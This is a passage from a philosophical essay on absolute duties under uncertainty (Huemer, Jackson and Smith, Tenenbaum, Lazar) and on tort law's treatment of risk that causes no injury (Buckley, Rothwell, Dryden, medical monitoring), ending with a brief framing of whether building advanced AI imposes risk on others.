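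Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers. First, the duty might rule out any act that could kill an innocent person, however small the probability. This would bring back paralysis, since it would forbid even driving a friend to the airport (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). An absolute duty to keep promises would be even worse, because almost any act might break a promise you made long ago and forgot. Second, the duty might rule out only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person. But hardly anything is certain, so the duty would hardly ever apply. Third, the duty might apply when the probability of killing an innocent person is above some threshold.

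Some absolutists hope to avoid the choice by forbidding only intentional killing. A driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, so these absolutists could apply the duty at any probability and still permit driving. Huemer points out that this doesn't resolve the case of the marksman, who would intend to kill the man in his sights and is unsure only whether the man is innocent. The absolutist could say that the marksman breaks the duty only if he intends to kill someone *innocent*. But that would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, since his plan would have worked just as well if every inhabitant had been a soldier. To condemn the pilot, the absolutist has to say that an intentional killing breaks the duty if the killer has good enough reason to think the victims are innocent, and must then say how much reason is enough.

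### The two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use this case to argue against a threshold. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but absolutely forbids killing one who has no idea of the danger. You don't know which kind either skier is.

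Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The chance of killing an innocent person is then:

- if you shoot one skier: 6%
- if you shoot both: 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.64%

So you may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because two probabilities just below any threshold will together exceed it. The conflict depends on the chances being independent. If the skiers were partners, either both guilty or both innocent, the chance of killing an innocent person would be 6% whether you shot one or two.

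An absolutist could judge each shot separately and conclude that you may shoot both skiers. But suppose you have only one bullet and can kill both with it. Firing it is a single act with an 11.64% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets you use determines whether you may save all twenty people.

### Keeping the possible victims separate

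In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the conflict disappears if the duty rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to his own 6% risk of wrongful death, which is below the threshold. No one can object to the 11.64% risk because no one bears it, so you may shoot both skiers with one bullet or two. The reply also explains why a state may run criminal courts even though they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, since the risk to any particular innocent person is small.

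The conflict returns if both risks fall on the same person. You might have two separate opportunities to save many lives, each exposing the same bystander to a 6% risk. You would then be permitted to take either opportunity but not both. Huemer makes this objection, as does *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (Jackson and Smith 2016). Huemer allows that it may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer.

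His other objection is more damaging. Joe is a soldier in a just war. He has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may or may not be a combatant. He can bomb a building that contains either 500 combatants or 500 innocent people. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. With a threshold of 10% for each person, the results are:

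| Tactic | Chance of wrongly killing any given person | Expected innocent deaths | Does the absolute duty forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 | Yes |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | No |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | No |

If Joe's only options were to shoot the brother or launch the missile, he would have to launch the missile. Thresholds on the victim's right led to a similar problem in the river case, but the problem is worse with an absolute duty, because no difference in the number of deaths could justify shooting the brother instead.

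In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) imagines that he wants to drive to a shop for new running shoes, but city officials tell him that driving will release a virus from his car. The virus will pass rapidly from person to person until it reaches someone who is not immune, and will kill that person. Driving would give each of seven billion people a one in seven billion chance of death, which is surely a small enough risk to impose on a passenger for the sake of the shoes. Yet he would be virtually certain to kill somebody, and he clearly may not drive. Tenenbaum adds that whoever dies will be a particular person with a particular claim, and that he could have anticipated this.

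Aboodi, Borer and Enoch solve the puzzle about the skiers, but their solution can't be a complete account of the duty not to kill. A second limit, on the total chance of killing anyone, would forbid the missile and the trip to the shop. But it would also forbid shooting both skiers, which would bring back the original conflict.

### Judging the pair as an act of its own

An absolutist might accept that you may shoot either skier but not both. *Permissibility and the aggregation of risks* discusses the suggestion that two permissible acts can together amount to a third act that is impermissible. For example, if there are two slices of cake and you promised to leave one for your sister, you may eat either slice but not both, because eating both would break your promise.

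The cake comparison is less helpful than it looks, because eating one slice makes it wrong to eat the other. Huemer's principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", covers only acts that are each permissible *whether or not* you do the other, and says that doing both is then permissible. For the cases to be alike, the absolutist has to say that shooting the first skier makes it wrong to shoot the second. The ten people threatened by the second skier would then die because you happened to start with the first, although the second is just as likely to be a murderer.

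Huemer thinks the reply fails completely for long series of acts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 10%, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is one in 10,000. After about 1,050 convictions, the chance that the court has punished at least one innocent person reaches 10%, and it would have to stop convicting people. If each juror counted only the risks from their own trials, different jurors would need different standards of proof. With a threshold of 5%, a juror who had once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new juror on the same trial would need to be only 95% sure.

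Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. Suppose he takes his dog to work at a large company where one colleague is allergic to dogs, but he doesn't know who. She will have a reaction only if she gets stuck in a lift with the dog for a long time, which is so unlikely that he may bring it. He then becomes the lift operator and rides up and down with the dog all day. Each trip is no more dangerous than before, but bringing the dog every day now puts his colleague at significant risk. It would still be permissible to bring the dog occasionally.

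This seems right about the dog, and it is some evidence that Huemer's principle has exceptions. But leaving a dog at home is only a small burden, so the example doesn't make it easier to accept refusing to shoot the second skier when ten people will die as a result.

### Multiplying the duty by the probability of breaching it

Huemer blames the problem on absolute priority rather than on duties themselves, because it also arises for theories about which outcomes are best. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away and can either help the poor or support two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which masterpieces take priority. On this view, each gift considered alone is a mistake,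 but giving to both artists is better than any amount of help for the poor, because the two gifts together raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold.

His solution is to let a large enough good outweigh any reason. If the duty not to kill an innocent person has weight *W*, an act with probability *p* of breaching it has a reason of weight *p* × *W* against it. Suppose that *W* is 100, meaning that someone would have to save more than 100 lives to justify killing one innocent person, and that killing a murderous skier counts for nothing. With a 6% chance of innocence, the comparison is:

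- one skier: 0.06 × 100 = 6, against 10 lives saved
- both skiers: 2 × 0.06 × 100 = 12, against 20 lives saved

You may shoot either skier or both, and the number of bullets doesn't matter. If the chance of innocence were 15%, the figures would be 15 against 10 for one skier and 30 against 20 for both, and you should shoot neither. Shooting the second skier doubles both sides of the comparison, so shooting both is permissible whenever shooting each one is. There is still a cut-off at a 10% chance of innocence, but it follows from the weight of the duty and the number of lives at stake. If each avalanche threatened only five people, the cut-off would be 5%.

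The theorist still has to choose *W*, which is no easier than choosing a threshold. But this view is much less permissive than consequentialism, since it forbids killing one innocent person to save five, or fifty. An absolutist will object that it permits killing one to save 101. Huemer replies that it is unclear what evidence supports an absolute duty over a very strong one.

Absolutists have tried to adapt the calculation, but giving the duty not to kill infinite weight doesn't help. Any fraction of an infinite weight is still infinite, so even a tiny chance of killing someone would require the driver to stay at home. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if we ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But as Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt*, the size of a chance depends on how we divide up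 the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore anything less likely than 1%. A 5% chance that the weather will turn is too large to ignore, but the firefighter could divide it into ten kinds of bad weather, each with a 0.5% chance, and ignore them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler method. The value of saving lives grows more slowly as the number rises and never exceeds, say, 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but enough lives can justify a risk of just under 10%. This lets an absolutist drive to the airport, but it doesn't solve the skier case. Suppose saving ten lives is worth 90 and saving twenty is worth 99. You may shoot one skier to save ten people, because the expected disvalue is only 0.06 × 1,000 = 60, but you may not shoot both to save twenty,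 because the expected disvalue is 120. The method also implies that saving the second group of ten adds only a tenth as much value as saving the first, which the people in the second group could fairly resent.

### Why a duty may not be something to multiply

Tenenbaum rejects this whole approach, which he calls the multiplicative model. Multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability makes sense if you want to produce as much of something as possible. But people who keep their duties are not trying to maximize duty-keeping, so it is unclear what the product measures. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, it doesn't follow that a one-in-ten chance of lying is a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

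Suppose you've forgotten what you promised your wife you would do. You're slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than to do anything else, though that's still not very likely. Buying it would give you the best chance of keeping the promise, but you don't seem to have a duty to buy it. Tenenbaum says your duty is to find out what you promised. If you can't, you can no longer keep the promise intentionally, though you may owe an apology. On his view, risk changes which acts are available to you, instead of attaching different probabilities to the same acts.

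Tenenbaum therefore proposes separate rules for separate kinds of act. One might forbid killing, another might forbid endangering someone's life except to secure a very significant good, and a third might permit trivial risks for small goods. The line between endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk is vague, and probability alone may not determine it. He says he drives poorly and shoots terribly, so he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. The proposal fits ordinary judgements about roulette and driving better than a calculation of expected harm does, but it leaves us to judge for ourselves which acts endanger someone.

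Tenenbaum assumes, for the sake of argument, an absolute duty on which you may shoot a skier only if you *know* that he is a murderer. If you know this about both skiers, you may shoot both. There are no probabilities to add up, so the conflict disappears. But the duty is very strict. Many people deny that you can know a lottery ticket will lose merely because the odds against it are a million to one. Suppose all but one of a million skiers are murderers, and one of the million, chosen at random, is about to bury ten people. If the odds don't give you knowledge, you must let the ten die.

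The appeal to knowledge also has trouble when the stakes rise. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, he charges children to pet his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. He may therefore let a girl pet it, even though she would be upset if a llama spat on her. He then learns that she has an allergy and that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. Now he should probably keep her away. Tenenbaum suggests that because the stakes are higher, he may no longer know that the llama won't spit, although he has learned nothing new about it. Some philosophers of knowledge would agree. A simpler explanation is that a small chance of a terrible harm is a stronger reason against an act than the same chance of a minor one, as the multiplicative model implies.

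### Lazar's decision theory for duties

Lazar, writing as a deontologist, defends multiplying the strength of each reason by the probability that it applies. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he argues that a threshold for killing, modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt, faces "insurmountable obstacles" and that decision theory is more promising. He agrees with Tenenbaum that deontologists can't justify this multiplication by appealing to its good results in the long run. In *Duty and Doubt*, he keeps only two ideas from standard decision theory: that we can compare the strengths of the reasons for and against an act, and that each reason should count in proportion to its probability of applying. These reasons can include a special reason not to kill anyone yourself, so the theory has room for side constraints.

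He gives up the rule that you must always choose the option with the highest expected value. Three cases show why:

- You may divert a runaway trolley from ten people towards two.
- If one trolley threatens your son and another threatens ten strangers, and you can stop only one, you may save your son.
- You may not divert a trolley from your son towards two people.

If a single scale measured all these reasons, the first two verdicts would rank saving your son above saving the ten, and saving the ten above not killing the two. Saving your son should then justify killing the two, but it doesn't. Lazar's explanation is that a reason can be strong enough to justify an act but not to require it. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but it can't require you to let your son die.

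One of the rules he proposes permits an act if no alternative is better in expectation. It also permits an act if every better alternative would impose an unreasonable expected burden on the agent, or would be better only because it benefited the agent. So if shooting the skiers would probably bring a third avalanche down on you, you could be permitted but not required to shoot.

In his brief direct answer to Tenenbaum, Lazar says that there may be other guides to action under uncertainty, such as what a person believes outright, but that using probability is at least defensible. He also lets the weight of a duty vary with the agent's information. On his view, killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more probable it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them more disrespect. This departs from standard decision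 theory, in which the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how probable it was. Tenenbaum could reply that if we have to adjust the weights until they give the right verdicts, multiplying them by probabilities explains very little. He had said that someone ingenious enough could find a mathematical function to match almost any set of verdicts, and that the more complicated the function, the less likely it is to explain them.

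Still, multiplication gives the most plausible answer about the skiers. Jackson and Smith's argument is therefore a serious objection to absolute duties, but not to duties that a large enough good can outweigh. Tenenbaum may be right that multiplication misdescribes even those duties, but it could still give the right verdicts.

Some deontologists who accept no absolute duty against killing still face a similar problem, because they agree with contractualists that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Suppose you can treat either one patient, who has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, or 100 million people with headaches, and that a headache, where it counts at all, counts as a millionth of a life. If the patient would die, the headaches don't count. But there is a 1% chance that he would survive anyway, and then they do:

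- treating the patient: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- treating the headaches: 0.01 × 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

Apparently you should treat the headaches, even though no number of headaches would outweigh the patient's life if he were certain to die. Lazar thinks deontologists could either avoid this result with a more complicated principle or stop objecting to adding up small benefits.

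## Tort law and wrongful risk that causes no injury

Huemer and Lazar judge an act by the evidence the agent had at the time, but a court hearing a negligence claim also has to consider what the act caused. Negligence is a central part of tort law, under which one private person can sue another for a wrong. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care towards her, that he breached this duty, that she suffered an injury, and that his breach caused the injury.

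Suppose two motorists drive down the same shopping street a minute apart, and each takes his eyes off the road for two seconds to read a sign. One hits a cyclist and breaks her back, and may owe her millions of dollars. The other has nobody in front of him and owes nothing, although he was just as careless. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discussed a similar pair of drivers in 1995.

Insurance narrows the gap in practice, because the premiums of careless drivers who hit nobody help to pay the damages owed by those who hit someone. But the unlucky driver is still the one who is liable, and if he has no insurance he must pay the damages himself.

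*The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) argues that a requirement of harm cannot help distinguish good risk-taking from bad, because the conduct is identical whether or not harm follows. That seems right about the driving, since both men should have watched the road. But a court also has to decide who pays the cyclist's medical bills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* considers whether victims, the community or the people responsible should bear the costs of life's misfortunes. The lucky driver owes no compensation because he left no costs to allocate, but this does not explain why the unlucky driver should bear the whole cost when many others were equally careless.

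### Why injury might complete the wrong

Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, separates theories on which civil liability serves public goals, such as deterring accidents or spreading losses, from theories based on individual rights. If the goal is deterrence, it is hard to see why a careless driver who happens to injure no one should escape liability. Charging every careless driver a small amount might discourage carelessness as effectively as charging a huge amount to the few who cause injury. Theories based on rights usually appeal to corrective justice, the principle that whoever wrongfully causes someone a loss owes that person repair.

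Ernest Weinrib holds that a tort is a single wrong that one person does and another suffers. If carelessness injures nobody, nobody has suffered the wrong, so the tort is complete only when an injury occurs. Arthur Ripstein reaches a similar conclusion by starting from what each person already has, her body and her property. On his account, a careless driver who hits a cyclist damages something she was entitled to keep intact, and his payment is the nearest available substitute for it. A pedestrian whom another careless driver narrowly misses still has everything she had before, so she needs no substitute.

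This explains compensation well, but it explains less convincingly who has been wronged, because some torts, such as trespass and battery, require no damage. Ripstein can say that people who commit them use what belongs to someone else. But a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman from across the street, with a one in six chance of killing her, commits neither tort if the gun doesn't fire. He doesn't commit assault either, which requires the victim to expect immediate contact, because she is asleep. She can't sue him for negligence because she has no injury, so she apparently has no claim against him in tort.

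Jules Coleman originally held that justice requires wrongful losses to be annulled, but not necessarily by the people who caused them. A fund to which every careless driver contributed could therefore satisfy his principle, and even a careless driver who injured no one might have to pay into it. In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), Coleman moved towards the view that the person responsible for a wrongful loss has the duty to repair it. On this view, the driver who injured no one has no such duty, because there is no loss to repair. But he could still have wronged the people he endangered, so a defender of a right against risk could accept Coleman's theory.

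Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, reject that possibility. A prosecutor can charge a man with attempted murder if he shoots and misses, but they argue that there are no "inchoate", or incomplete, torts. On their theory of civil recourse, tort law gives victims of wrongs a way to act against the wrongdoers. They hold that the duty in negligence is a duty to take care not to injure others, rather than a duty to avoid creating risks of injury. The lucky driver was careless but injured nobody, so on their view nobody is entitled to recourse against him.

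If Goldberg and Zipursky are right, negligence law recognises a claim only against culpable harm, a kind of claim Thomson found puzzling. On their view, a cyclist has a legal right that others not injure her *through carelessness*. But this doesn't show that people lack a moral claim against the carelessness itself.

Lawyers often treat the need for harm as a general feature of tort law. Even Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?*, wrote that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". Adar and Ronen Perry (2023) collect and dispute many such statements in *Negligence Without Harm*. The usual list of elements gives their side some support. If the lucky driver breached a duty of care to the pedestrian, it is natural to say that he failed to take the care he owed her. Goldberg and Zipursky have to say that "breach" here refers to only one ingredient of a wrong.

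### Fletcher and the aeroplane

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) asks which injuries people should have to put up with as part of living together. He answers that a victim has a right to recover if her injury results from a non-reciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in order from the risks she imposes on the defendant.

Fletcher's example is flying. A pilot endangers people in the houses below, but they do nothing comparable to endanger him. If his plane crashes into a house, Fletcher thinks he should pay even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither should have to pay unless one was negligent. This was also the position of the latest version of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, when Fletcher was writing.

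The alternative, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, compares the risk's benefits and harms to society. If flying does more good than harm, the people in the house must bear their own loss. Fletcher objects that this decides a dispute between two people by asking what suits everyone else.

Fletcher bases his theory on each person's right to the greatest security from risk compatible with equal security for everyone. That sounds like a right against risk, and it resembles Hansson's fair exchange. But Fletcher gives the householder compensation only if the risk injures her. He also denies that a violation of equal security must entitle her to stop the flights or have the pilot punished, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. Everyone under the flight path has less than an equal share of security, but only those the plane hits receive compensation.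 If compensation stands in for equal security, as Fletcher says, the others seem to have a claim to it as well.

Fletcher says that people who drive negligently might impose reciprocal risks on one another. On this view, if two equally careless drivers collide, neither should be liable, even if only one of them is left unable to walk, so luck still determines who bears the loss.

Fletcher provides a model for Thomson's claim that the man at the light switch infringed his neighbour's right but owes nothing for it. Fletcher separates the victim's right to recover from the question of whether this defendant should pay. In one case, a cab driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although pedestrians were nearby. The court excused him because it could not fairly expect him to stay in the cab. In Fletcher's view, such an excuse leaves the victim's right intact, even though she can't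 collect from the person who endangered her.

### Exposure without illness

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so courts have had to decide whether people can sue while they are still healthy. From 1985 to 1988, Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a commuter railroad, spent about an hour of each working day around asbestos, and often covered himself in dust while removing insulation. He had no symptoms, but one of his experts put his added risk of death at 1% to 5%, and another at 1% to 3%. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley sued under a federal statute that allows railroad workers to recover for an "injury" caused by their employer's negligence, and asked for damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of extra check-ups.

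The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both of Buckley's claims in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). The majority held that he could not recover for distress unless he developed symptoms. Earlier claimants who had recovered for fright had usually faced immediate injury, for instance from a train that narrowly missed them. The majority also refused him a lump sum for medical check-ups, but left open whether the statute might allow a more limited remedy. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed about the check-ups.

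The majority's reasons were mainly practical. An estimated 21 million Americans had encountered asbestos at work, and jurors would find it hard to judge whether someone's distress at a rise in risk from, say, 23% to 28% was genuine and reasonable. Payments to healthy people might also leave less for people who later fell ill. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200 in total, while a group representing asbestos manufacturers had settled claims by injured people for about $12,500 on average.

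Buckley may still have had a complaint. The majority wrote that he "has suffered wrong at the hands of a negligent employer". This was a passing remark in a case about a statute, so it is a weak basis for a theory, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that an employer wrongs nobody until somebody falls ill.

In 2003 the same court let railroad workers who already had asbestosis, a lung disease, recover damages for their fear of cancer. Other courts took *Buckley* as a guide to state law. The U.S. Department of Justice cites a 1999 Texas decision that rejected a claim for distress after mere exposure to asbestos, and a 2001 Alabama decision that rejected a claim for medical monitoring without injury or illness.

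The highest court in Massachusetts took a different view in *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009). Long-term smokers without lung cancer wanted the tobacco company to pay for a court-supervised programme of chest scans. The court held that smokers could bring such a claim if they proved, among other things, that the company's negligence had led to at least subcellular changes that substantially increased their risk of serious disease. They also had to show that an effective test existed and that early detection would significantly improve their prospects. The court therefore allowed claims by people who were not ill, but it required a physical change and a present medical need, and a sleeper who survived Russian roulette would have neither.

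In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), residents alleged that work on the city's water mains had increased the danger of lead in their drinking water. The Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk of harm is not itself an injury. In 2024, however, a draft from the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatement*, proposed letting people recover the cost of medical monitoring without present bodily harm if wrongful conduct had exposed them to a significant risk of serious future harm and the monitoring was reasonable and necessary.

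Schwartz and Appel (2024), writing about the draft, cite a Kentucky decision for the principle that "with no injury there can be no cause of action". Schwartz had represented the American Tort Reform Association, which supported the railroad in *Buckley*. On the other side, Geistfeld (2024) argues in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring* that there is no principled reason to give existing physical harms priority over future ones. In his view, if a careless defendant should have spent money to prevent an injury, it can be fair to make the defendant pay now for tests that reduce the chance of it. Geistfeld would subtract whatever the claimant's health insurance pays, so that more money remains for people who are already ill.

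Geistfeld's argument works best when a test can prevent serious illness. It doesn't support payment for exposure to a danger that no test can reduce, although such a danger is, if anything, worse. The argument therefore supports a right to receive help in avoiding harm more than a right to be paid for having been exposed to risk.

Goldberg and Zipursky can also accept claims for medical monitoring, because they describe monitoring as an order that a court makes before any tort is complete, not as compensation for a completed tort. This explains why judges who allow such claims often prefer a supervised fund to a lump sum, as the New Jersey Supreme Court did in 1987. Goldberg and Zipursky treat some claims for fear differently. They think a claim is closely related to assault if an objective threat of disease caused the fear.

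*Tortious Toxics* (2001) goes further and argues that poisoning someone's surroundings can wrong her before she falls ill, because it offends against her autonomy and dignity. On this view, exposure to a toxin resembles battery or trespass more than negligence. The comparison fits Buckley's case, since he had asbestos dust on his body. But if contact with a toxin is enough to wrong someone, Railton's problem about harmless particles of smoke returns. If the wrong depends on danger instead, the comparison with trespass no longer explains much.

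### Plaques and platinum

British judges have relied less on the practical consequences and more on what counts as damage. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), employers had negligently let the claimants breathe asbestos at work, and the claimants had developed pleural plaques, patches of scarring around the lungs. The plaques show that asbestos has entered the body, but they almost never cause symptoms and do not lead to other diseases. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the claims. Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques* reports that neither the risk of future illness nor anxiety about it counted as damage. Lord Hope called the plaques a form of injury, but said that a claim for them had "no value at all". Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords* notes that the decision reversed 20 years of settled practice.

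The Scottish Parliament responded with an Act of 2009 that made pleural plaques an actionable injury. Insurers challenged the Act, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011), according to CMS's *Supreme Court Backs Pleural Plaques Compensation Law*. Although the plaques do very little harm by themselves, the Act does not recognise a right against risk. A Scottish worker who breathed the same dust but developed no plaques or other listed condition gains nothing from it, even if his risk of cancer is just as high.

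In a later case, *Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that workers who were not ill had suffered an actionable injury. They had become sensitised to platinum salts while working in factories that made catalytic converters. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Sensitisation to allergy is physical injury* (2018) explains that sensitisation produces an antibody but no symptoms. Further exposure would probably cause an allergy, so the workers had to avoid platinum salts. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports that the court found an injury because sensitisation had impaired their bodily capacity for work.

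This distinction seems fair. A worker with pleural plaques can do everything he could before, while a sensitised worker has to give up certain jobs. The decision fits Railton's point that a toxin can make someone more vulnerable before it makes him ill. It also resembles Oberdiek's argument that danger takes away options, although the judges relied on a change in the workers' bodies and not on lost options alone. A healthy worker who left the factory out of fear might have lost the same wages, but he would not have had this injury.

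### Charging for the risk itself

Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, defends the more radical view that people should be liable for the risks they create, whether or not anyone is injured. A driver controls how carefully he drives, but not whether a cyclist is in front of him. If people should answer for what they do and not for their luck, two equally careless drivers should owe the same, even if only one of them hits a cyclist.

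Suppose that each careless glance has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million injury. Every careless driver would then owe

1/10,000 × $1,000,000 = $100.

Ten thousand such drivers would together pay $1 million, the expected cost of the injuries they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, one of them might owe the whole sum and the others nothing.

Wrongful risk that causes no injury is hard to prove. Once the lucky driver looks back at the road, there is usually no evidence that he looked away. Even when everyone agrees that someone was careless, they may disagree about how large the risk was. If we value a death at $1 million, Buckley's claim would be worth $50,000 by his experts' highest estimate and $10,000 by their lowest.

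But liability for risk can also solve a problem of proof. Imagine 100 workers whose employer carelessly raises their chance of dying from cancer from 23% to 28%, the figures in the Supreme Court's illustration. About 28 will die of cancer, five of them because of the exposure. For each of the 28, the probability that the exposure was responsible is

5/28 ≈ 18%.

A claimant normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness *probably* caused her injury. None of these families can do that, so the employer pays nothing for five deaths. If it had to pay for the risk, it would owe each of the 100 workers 5% of $1 million, or $5 million in all, which matches the harm it causes. (Some asbestos diseases have few other causes, which makes it easier for their victims to prove what made them ill.)

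In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused, by three votes to two, to treat a patient's lost chance of survival as an injury in its own right. A doctor had wrongly told Mr Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, he couldn't prove that the delay had deprived him of a cure. If 100 patients lost the same chance, about 17 would die within ten years because of the delay, but none of their families could recover damages for the lost chance.

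Some American courts do compensate lost chances of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts patient died after his doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer. The jury found that he had lost a 37.5% chance of survival and valued the full loss at $875,000, so his family received

0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125.

This is close to Schroeder's idea, but the patient had died. When a court doesn't know what caused a death, it can award damages in proportion to a probability without also awarding damages for risks that caused no harm.

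Liability for risk would help in some cases where defendants can't pay for the injuries they cause. Most uninsured drivers could pay $100 for imposing a risk, but few could pay $1 million for an injury. A manufacturer whose product causes cancer 30 years later may have closed by then, so charging it early would collect money while it can still pay. But healthy claimants might use up that money. If all 21 million workers in the estimate from *Buckley* had claimed $950 for one year's check-ups, their claims would have totalled almost $20 billion.

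Double recovery is a more fundamental problem. Suppose the employer pays each of its 100 workers $50,000 for the risk, and five later die. If their families can still sue for $1 million each, the employer will pay $10 million in total for $5 million of harm. Subtracting the earlier payments from the families' awards only lowers the total to $9.75 million. But if the families can't sue again, each gets only $50,000 for a loss of $1 million, while the 95 workers who never fell ill keep the same amount.

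The obvious solution is for the employer to pay $5 million into a fund for the workers who fall ill, so that the employer pays the right amount and the victims receive full compensation. But the healthy workers then get only protection against future loss, as in McCarthy's guarantee, and no payment for having been in danger. The arrangement resembles Coleman's early theory more than a debt to each person exposed. A court administering the money still faces Nozick's choice between paying only victims and paying everyone exposed.

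Medical monitoring avoids much of this difficulty. A scan costs money now, whether or not the worker later falls ill, so a worker who gets cancer can recover damages for the cancer without being paid twice for the scan. The court in *Donovan* accordingly said that a claim for monitoring would not prevent a smoker from suing later if she developed cancer.

### What the law does before anyone is hurt

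A judge can sometimes issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, to prevent an injury that hasn't happened yet. In the English case *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a papermaker relied on clean water from a river. An alkali manufacturer was piling up waste on the bank upstream, and a noxious liquid would eventually flow out of it. The judge refused an injunction because the danger was not imminent, and someone might find a way to make the liquid harmless before it reached the river. The papermaker could return to court if the danger became more pressing.

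In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an injunction that closed a chemical waste site near homes in the village of Wilsonville and required its operator to remove the waste. The site had not yet injured the residents, but the court considered the threatened harm serious and probable enough to justify the order.

Injunctions can serve simply to protect the right not to be injured, even though they look like the best evidence for a legal right against risk because the person in danger can request an injunction herself. A court can freeze a debtor's bank account if he seems likely to hide the money before he has to pay, but this doesn't show that his creditor had a general right that he keep the money safe. Similarly, the papermaker may have had only a right to clean water, which an injunction would have protected in advance. Once the danger has passed, there is usually nothing left to prohibit,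 so the sleeper can't get an injunction against last night's game.

Regulation applies more widely, since officials can set limits for a whole industry without identifying anyone who will fall ill. American rules already required employers to provide medical monitoring for workers exposed to asbestos, and the majority in *Buckley* gave this as a reason for not creating a new right to sue. But a worker usually can't release her employer from such a rule by agreeing to breathe more asbestos, and any fine goes to the government. The rule looks more like a public duty than a claim she controls. It still protects her, though, which might be enough to give her some kind of right on an interest theory of rights.

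Criminal law comes closest to condemning pure risk directly. The Model Penal Code, a set of proposed laws that many American states have drawn on, makes it an offence to recklessly do something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. The Code presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he believes it is loaded. A prosecutor could therefore rely on the presumption against a man who plays low-risk roulette with 100,000 revolvers, but not against a man who makes toast. The presumption depends on the act of aiming a gun, not on a threshold of probability, which is roughly how most people seem to judge the two cases.

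But a prosecutor decides whether to bring that charge, and can bring it even if the sleeper has forgiven the player. If she has a moral claim against him, the criminal law gives her little control over it. A court could give her more control by letting her sue for a nominal sum, as owners can when a trespasser does no damage. The practical worries in *Buckley* would count for little here, because she could prove what happened if a neighbour had filmed it, there would be few similar claims, and a token award would not pay her twice for an injury. Her lack of a remedy is harder to explain on practical grounds than Buckley's was. Weinrib, Ripstein, and Goldberg and Zipursky can explain it by denying that the player committed a private wrong against her, while someone who accepts a right against risk should probably regard it as a gap in the law.

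## Whether building advanced AI imposes a risk on others

If a neighbour filmed a game of roulette, the sleeper can prove who aimed the gun and work out her chance of dying. Someone who thinks that AI companies are endangering everybody has a much harder task. A complaint based on rights needs three premises:

1. Building advanced AI creates a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. The developers impose that chance on other people.
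3. People have a claim that others not impose such risks on them without sufficient justification.

Thomson rejects the third premise, and McCarthy accepts a stronger claim. The first two premises depend much more on evidence about AI and the companies that build it.

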